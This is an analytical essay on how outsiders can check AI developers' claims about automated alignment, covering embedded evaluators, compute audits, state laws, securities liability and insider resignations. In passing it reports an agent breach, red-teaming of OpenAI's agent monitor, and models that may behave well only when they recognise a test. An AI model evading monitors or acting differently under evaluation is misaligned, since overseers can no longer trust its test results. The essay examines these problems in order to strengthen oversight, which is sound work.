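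METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without permission. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR's team does not see customer data, legally privileged material or, in general, the models' architecture. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

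Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or send them home, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

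The number of examiners is another difference. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab. He said they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would leave some things unreviewed.

He is right about isolated problems, but a small team can still detect widespread ones. Suppose the six evaluators read a random 10% of the relevant documents. If only one document reveals a problem, they have a 10% chance of reading it. If 20 documents reveal it, they have an 88% chance of reading at least one. An executive's private doubts might appear in a single message, while a policy of withholding computing power from alignment research would show up in many documents.

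METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, have also worked inside OpenAI. In October METR reported that one employee from each organisation had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. This kind of work is useful because it tests a safeguard directly rather than relying on a description of it.

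Their investigation of OpenAI's July breach had tighter limits. OpenAI initially planned a two-day site visit, though it invited the investigators back twice. They could not run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. Critics pointed out that the investigation covered only July 7 to 13 and a fixed list of seven questions, and that OpenAI could redact the result. The findings were still much more informative than OpenAI's own account alone, but the company had set the limits of an inquiry into its own conduct.

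| Arrangement | Who chose or chooses the reviewer | Who can cut the published text |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report | Anthropic | Anthropic could check it for confidential material, and changed nothing |
| Reviews that Anthropic's current policy requires | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Reviewers must leave out confidential material |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, within categories set in advance |
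| Investigation of OpenAI's July breach | OpenAI | OpenAI, according to critics |

METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should make it less dependent on any one developer. But developers still provide much of what evaluators need to do their work. OpenAI, for example, supplied the AI models that METR used to analyse the breach. That usage would have cost about $400,000 at OpenAI's normal prices. An evaluator that can raise money elsewhere may still hesitate to offend the only company that can give it access.

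In its June policy proposals, Anthropic (2026) described a related danger, "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most generous evaluator. It suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones at random, and that the industry could pay them through a common fund. Random assignment would make evaluators more independent than any current arrangement does. Anthropic is due to publish a more detailed proposal on the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators by December 15.

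Other companies may follow Anthropic. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and six companies including Google, Meta and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. If every other large developer let in evaluators on the same terms, one company's refusal would reveal more than it does now.

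### Grades from public evidence

Outsiders have to rely mostly on what a company publishes. The best-known attempt to compare companies this way is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its summer edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

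Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each with a C. In existential safety, which includes plans for keeping very advanced AI under control, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. The index also concluded that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. This directly criticizes the leaders' sincerity about safety in general, not about automated alignment specifically.

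The grades are much more useful for comparing what companies disclose than for judging what they believe. A careless company that published a lot could get a better grade than a careful but secretive one. One indicator is whether a company answered the survey, which four of the nine did not. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so part of a company's grade reflects whether it agrees with the institute.

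The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the small gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is larger than the disagreement among the experts. The evidence also stops on June 3, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's breach, the training pauses or METR's move into Anthropic. None of the indicators measures whether automated alignment is working.

### Which claims outsiders could verify

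Developers' claims about automated alignment are probably easiest to check when they concern a share of computing power, because chips leave records. Dean and Larsen propose job logs, which an auditor could check against a developer's cloud bills and chip purchases. Anthropic is already building central records that an auditor could use. It aims to have them cover all its critical AI development by January 1, 2027, mainly so that it can detect security threats and misconduct by people or models.

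The main obstacle is secrecy, since Anthropic considers information about its computing power commercially sensitive. But a percentage reveals much less to rivals than a total, so an auditor could certify that 6% of a company's research compute went to safety without publishing how many chips the company had.

Test results are also fairly easy to check if an outsider can run the same test on the same model. METR, for instance, uses its own software tasks to estimate how long a task Claude models can handle. But the outsider has to know that the model is the same one. Brundage says a lab could deceive auditors by choosing which model to show them, and cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly during official tests than on the road.

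Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It built this to protect its own systems, but a version that outsiders could trust would let them confirm that the model they tested was the one the company used.

The claim that AI is succeeding at alignment research is much harder to verify. An evaluator can confirm that an AI system reduced a known fault on a known test, which is roughly what Anthropic reported in August. But the developer's larger claim is that such work will make future models safe, even from faults nobody has thought to test for. METR made a similar point in its 2025 review about exercises in which auditors looked for faults Anthropic had planted. The planted faults were broad and easy to trigger, so finding them showed little about whether the auditors would catch subtle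 or rare ones.

Rare faults are also easy to miss by chance. If a repaired model misbehaves dangerously in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks will miss the fault about 90% of the time. Repeating the test at another laboratory doesn't help much, because it will probably miss the fault too.

More capable models may behave well only when they recognise that they are being tested. METR thought Claude Opus 4 might have learned to do this without mentioning it in its written reasoning. An evaluator would then be unable to tell from a clean result whether a model had become safer or better at recognising tests.

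Evaluators also increasingly need AI to do the checking. METR had to use OpenAI's models to read the records of the July breach. One of them described an agent's act without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive, so METR's staff had to correct the analysis. They found no specific evidence that the model had done this on purpose. But if AI systems do the alignment research and similar systems judge whether it worked, both may overlook the same faults.

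Finally, someone has to estimate what would have happened without AI. A developer might truthfully report that AI did 80% of the work on a successful safety method, even if its human researchers would have found the same method a week later. Outsiders could estimate the difference only by giving people and AI systems matched problems, with similar time and computing power. They can't yet run that comparison on companies' best internal models, just as they couldn't check OpenAI's verdict on its research intern.

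An outsider can verify the inputs to automated alignment and its results on particular tests, but has to use judgement to decide whether the whole programme is succeeding. A developer that wants more trust could let an embedded evaluator attend the meetings where its researchers discuss failures. The evaluator is more likely to learn of private doubts about automated alignment there than from benchmark scores.

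### What state law punishes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer than any other American law to banning insincere optimism about AI safety. It forbids developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage it. Catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, so a false claim about progress in alignment could plausibly fall under this rule.

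The law makes an exception for statements that are made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. This protects a sincere optimist with decent evidence, even if automated alignment later fails, but not a strategic optimist, who does not speak in good faith.

The exception requires a statement to be reasonable as well as sincere, so it might not protect people who came to believe the claim because it was convenient, if the evidence they had was clearly against it.

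But proving a violation would be difficult. California's attorney general, the only person who can sue for these penalties, would need evidence such as internal messages showing that executives doubted what they said in public. The attorney general would also have to show that the statement was false or misleading, which is possible for "our system repaired nine of twelve faults" but very hard for "we are optimistic about automated alignment".

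SB 53 also requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework and follow it. This gives a company's promises some legal force until the company amends its framework, which it can do as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Some published promises also fall outside the framework that the law enforces. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that the policy may serve some legal requirements, but that the company addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. Breaking a promise in the policy would therefore not necessarily break the law, though a misleading statement in it about catastrophic risk still could.

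SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers developers above the same revenue threshold and also penalises false statements. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with just over $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 17 hours, and one with $50 billion does so in less than 11 minutes.

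A fine separates sincere from strategic developers only if a strategic developer expects to pay more than it gains from being believed. If that gain is $10 billion, a $1 million fine is 10,000 times too small, even if the developer is certain to be fined. Fining each false statement separately would help a little, but no company is likely to make the thousands of false statements needed for the fines to exceed the gain.

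A lawsuit by a state could do damage beyond the fine by exposing internal documents and giving customers, staff and investors a reason to doubt everything else the company says. For a company that markets itself as careful, that damage might be much larger than the fine, but it depends on a state bringing a case.

Illinois's SB 315 could raise the chance that someone notices a violation. Starting in 2028, it will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, which no other state had required when Illinois passed the law in 2026. The audits will be most useful if auditors can examine the evidence behind a company's safety claims. If they only check whether the company followed its own procedures, a strategic developer could pass every year. Anthropic's own annual compliance review has this narrower scope, covering whether the company kept its main procedural commitments but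 not how well they worked.

Anthropic has proposed stronger penalties than these laws contain. In June it recommended that the federal government prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about required safety work. It also proposed fines for companies that skip required evaluations or fail to report incidents, with larger fines for repeated violations and for companies with more worldwide revenue. It named no percentage, but a 1% fine on $50 billion in revenue would be $500 million, which is 500 times the maximum under SB 53 but still much less than $10 billion. The proposal counts slightly in Anthropic's favour, because a company that planned to mislead regulators would have little reason to ask for it. It counts for less because Anthropic circulated a weaker bill in the autumn.

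### What companies tell investors

Anthropic exposed itself to much larger penalties when it sold shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company if the documents it files for a share offering contain a materially untrue statement or a misleading omission. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Damages depend mainly on how far the share price has fallen. If a company sold $50 billion of shares and they lost a fifth of their value when the truth came out, it could owe up to $10 billion.

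In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a company's sincere opinion is not an untrue statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. The company can be liable if it did not hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the basis for the opinion that a reasonable investor would need. If a developer wrote in its prospectus that it believed automated alignment would work, its liability could therefore depend on whether its optimism was sincere or strategic.

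Blog posts and interviews carry less legal risk than a prospectus. Investors can sue over misleading statements outside a prospectus, but they generally have to show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. Courts also tend to dismiss vague optimism as sales talk that no sensible investor relies on. A company can therefore put its most hopeful language in an essay and leave it out of the prospectus.

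In its June essay on self-improvement, Anthropic argued for keeping the option to pause, and in its October filing it warned investors what pauses could cost the company. These positions are compatible, but neither shows how likely Anthropic thinks AI is to solve alignment.

Even a much gloomier warning would be weak evidence of private doubt. Companies have to tell investors about their main risks, and investors are far more likely to sue over an omitted risk than an exaggerated one. Lawyers therefore advise companies to include almost every serious risk they can think of, so both sincere and strategic optimists would warn that alignment might fail.

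For this reason, an admission in an essay can be better evidence of what the writer thinks than the same admission in a prospectus. Nobody required Pachocki to publish his warning about unsolved alignment, so it is stronger evidence of his views than a similar sentence that lawyers added to a filing.

In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had allegedly discovered a security failure and then warned of such failures only as a possibility. An AI developer might face a similar claim if it warns that its models "could" attack real computer systems when they already have. Readers can therefore learn something when a company's filing changes "could" to "has", or adds a specific failure to a general warning.

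OpenAI has also been preparing to go public, and the same rules apply to any prospectus it issues. Comparing the two companies' general warnings would probably reveal little, because similar lawyers will have written them. A hopeful statement would be more informative, such as one saying that the company believes AI systems will be able to align its next generation of models, followed by the evidence for and against. If executives privately thought otherwise, emails showing this could cost the company billions of dollars. A sincerely optimistic company would have less to fear from including the statement, but its lawyers would probably still advise against it.

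## What insiders have given up, signed or said on leaving

Employees of AI companies see which experiments fail and hear how executives talk in private, things an investigator would have to go to court to learn. A few have given up money to speak about them, which is evidence that they believe what they say. But most of them spoke about how their companies behave and said much less about whether AI can do alignment research.

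### Kokotajlo and the price of speaking

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI, which OpenAI defines as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned.

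Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement because he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, although a confidentiality agreement from when he joined still limited what he could reveal. By his own estimate, the shares he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox published the terms, Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never used the clause to cancel anyone's shares and that he had not known about it, as Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Altman also promised to fix the paperwork, so Kokotajlo may have kept his shares in the end. But he expected to lose them when he refused, which is strong evidence that he distrusted OpenAI.

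Distrusting OpenAI is different from doubting automated alignment. Kokotajlo later came closer to the subject of automated alignment in *AI 2027*, a forecast he and colleagues wrote as a story. In its happier ending, developers pause at the last minute to solve alignment. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, reports that he called this a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for. Someone could agree with him and still expect AI to be good at alignment research.

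The exit agreement also affects what outsiders can infer when someone leaves quietly. William Saunders, who had worked on the Superalignment team, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when people asked why. Suppose half of all leavers are worried about safety, and 60% of those, and nobody else, would speak out if free to. The chance that a silent leaver is worried is then 29%. If the agreement cuts that 60% to 5%, the chance is 49%, so outsiders learn almost nothing from silence beyond the 50% they started with.

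### Leike left the company but kept the plan

Jan Leike's resignation in May 2024 bears more directly on automated alignment, because he had co-led the team that OpenAI set up to attempt it. He complained about the company's priorities, including the compute it had refused his team. He then joined Anthropic, a rival, and kept working on the same idea, which he would have had little reason to do if he had concluded that AI could not do the research.

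His resignation is therefore evidence against OpenAI's commitment to the plan, while his next job suggests that he still believed in it. The job is only modest evidence, though, because he may have given up nothing by moving. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was heading for a stock-market valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so any shares he received on joining are probably worth a great deal.

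### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 to study poetry and warned that the world was "in peril". The Frontair View's *The Poet Who Saw Mythos First*, a blog post sympathetic to him, calls his resignation letter cryptic. His warning was general, and his team worked on problems such as keeping Claude from helping people build biological weapons, so the warning is weak evidence of what he thinks about automated alignment.

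Jacob Coxon was more specific when he resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that none of his shares there would vest until he had worked six. He still owned shares in OpenAI. But he was also leaving the industry, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, and that may have cost him more than the unvested shares. For comparison, Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI's stock pay averages $1.5 million per employee.

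How much an employee gives up by resigning depends on equity terms like these. OpenAI dropped its own six-month wait for equity to vest in December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), so a recruit who quits OpenAI after four months now gives up less than Coxon did. Former employees who keep shares they cannot sell have a reason to avoid hurting the company's value, even without a non-disparagement clause. A former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just started his own company, told Fortune (2026) in July that his locked-up equity was a "huge proportion of my net worth".

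Coxon addressed automated alignment only indirectly. He wrote that trying to "speedrun alignment" should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". By that standard, a developer that put its chance of success at 80% should still not go ahead. A person could share his objection to taking the risk and still believe that automated alignment will probably work. As Stanciuc notes, Coxon did not call either company's safety work fake.

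He also said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. This is direct testimony, from someone who had worked at both companies, that public and private statements differ. But the fear he described was that AI could kill everyone, which is compatible with optimism about automated alignment. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was right, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. If automated alignment has a 20% chance of failing, and half of those failures would kill everyone, the risk is 10%. So someone who gives that figure may be as confident in automated alignment as the sincere optimist in the earlier examples.

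NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* includes Hubinger's fuller reply, in which he rated the risk from present models as low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from self-improvement. Nolan reported that his colleague Samuel Marks, who does alignment research and was speaking for himself, wrote that concern rises with seniority and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

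Both men kept their jobs and probably lost little by speaking up. According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Dario Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. These were still awkward things for a company's staff to say shortly before it sold shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?*, concluded that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the share offering.

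### Pacing the Frontier

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter with a one-sentence request for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,324 signatures by the start of August, according to Willison (2026). Amodei, Leike and Jakub Pachocki signed, as did Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan.

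Many signers risked very little, because they were agreeing with their employers. Anthropic endorsed the letter, which was consistent with its own June offer to slow down if others did. OpenAI agreed that the world might one day need to pace AI, and Altman said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing may have taken more nerve at Meta, which declined to comment for Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

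Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's staff may be more worried than the others, or they may have found it easier to sign because their chief executive already had.

The letter also committed nobody to slowing down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying "they don’t want a pause". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reports a cheap-talk argument that Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, made in September. He told Amodei and Altman that they are the frontier and can slow down without anyone's permission. He was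 answering the two chief executives' later calls for pacing, but his point applies to any signer who runs a company, though not to an ordinary researcher, who can only argue or leave.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that rules on pacing would protect established companies from new competitors. If so, employees with shares in those companies might even profit from what they signed.

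The letter arguably binds its signers a little. Executives who publicly asked for the means to slow down will look foolish if they oppose those means later. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge. An employee who knows that a thousand others share a worry takes less risk in raising it at work. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, vouches for the sincerity of the signers he knows, though his endorsement is cheap talk too.

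But signers risk little by going back on the letter, because they asked for tools without saying when anyone should use them. A signer could support building the tools and then oppose every proposal to slow down. Companies can also lobby against what their staff have signed. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores, quoted by Axios, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, which any verified slowdown would probably need.

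Mowshowitz thinks the letter's wording was deliberately vague, and he defends this as necessary to get so many signatures. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, thought the letter was "softpedaling" the danger. Each signature is weaker evidence of the signer's views when people who disagree can sign the same text. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. The letter is a pooling outcome on automated alignment, because an optimist who wants time for AI to do the research and a doubter who expects AI to fail at it could both sign.

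A reader of Mowshowitz's post contrasted the letter with the one OpenAI employees sent their board in November 2023, threatening to leave unless it reinstated Altman. The board gave way. AI researchers could make a similar threat about safety, such as promising to resign if their company starts a self-improvement run that an outside evaluator has not approved. Far fewer would sign, but their signatures would be much better evidence of what they believe.

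### Who leaves and who stays

People who resign in protest are unrepresentative of a company's staff. If 200 of 1,000 researchers doubt their employer's safety plan and 20 of the doubters quit, the public hears from 20 doubters and no believers. The resignations show that some informed people have doubts, but not how many remaining colleagues share them.

Departures can also make a company more optimistic even if nobody changes their mind. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's count that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August 2024. Suppose a team of 30 is split evenly between believers in automated alignment and doubters, and 12 doubters and two believers leave. Believers then make up 13 of the remaining 16, so polls taken before and after the departures would show their share rising from 50% to 81%.

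Staying at a lab is poor evidence of optimism, partly because the pay is so good and partly because a worried person might also stay. Coxon said his Anthropic colleagues understood the stakes and kept working because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Hubinger is also worried, and he still leads Anthropic's alignment science team.

People who join have similar motives, and what they publish about those motives may not be fully independent. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, he shared his essay about the move with both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, though he wrote that he spoke only for himself.

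### What a costly act of optimism would look like

A worried employee can show it by quitting, but an optimistic one has no equally obvious way to show optimism, because an optimist would naturally keep a very well-paid job. Owning company shares doesn't show it either, since they can rise because of new products while alignment research goes badly. If an alignment failure destroyed the economy, the shares would be worthless, but so would the cash that a doubter might have preferred.

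Pay tied to alignment results would be more revealing. Suppose a company lets each alignment researcher swap $1.5 million of stock for a $3 million bonus, paid only if its AI system passes an independently judged alignment test by a set date. A researcher who puts the chance of passing at 80% would expect $2.4 million on average from the bonus and gain by swapping. One who puts it at 30% would expect only $0.9 million and do better to keep the stock. Any bonus between about $1.9 million and $5 million would give the first researcher a reason to swap and the second a reason not to.

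The researchers should choose in secret, and an outside auditor should publish only the share who accepted, so that nobody would feel pressure to look confident in front of a manager. The published share would be an estimate of what some of the best-informed people in the company believe, including those who never resign or sign anything.

Cautious optimists might still refuse, but the company could persuade some by offering the swap on a tenth of the stock. The evaluator would also have to hide the test from the researchers, because they would gain from gaming it.

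An executive's bet would have to be public and stake a sizeable fraction of their own shares. None of the insiders described here is known to have made such a bet. A researcher or executive may have made a similar one privately, but outsiders can't learn anything from a bet they don't know about.
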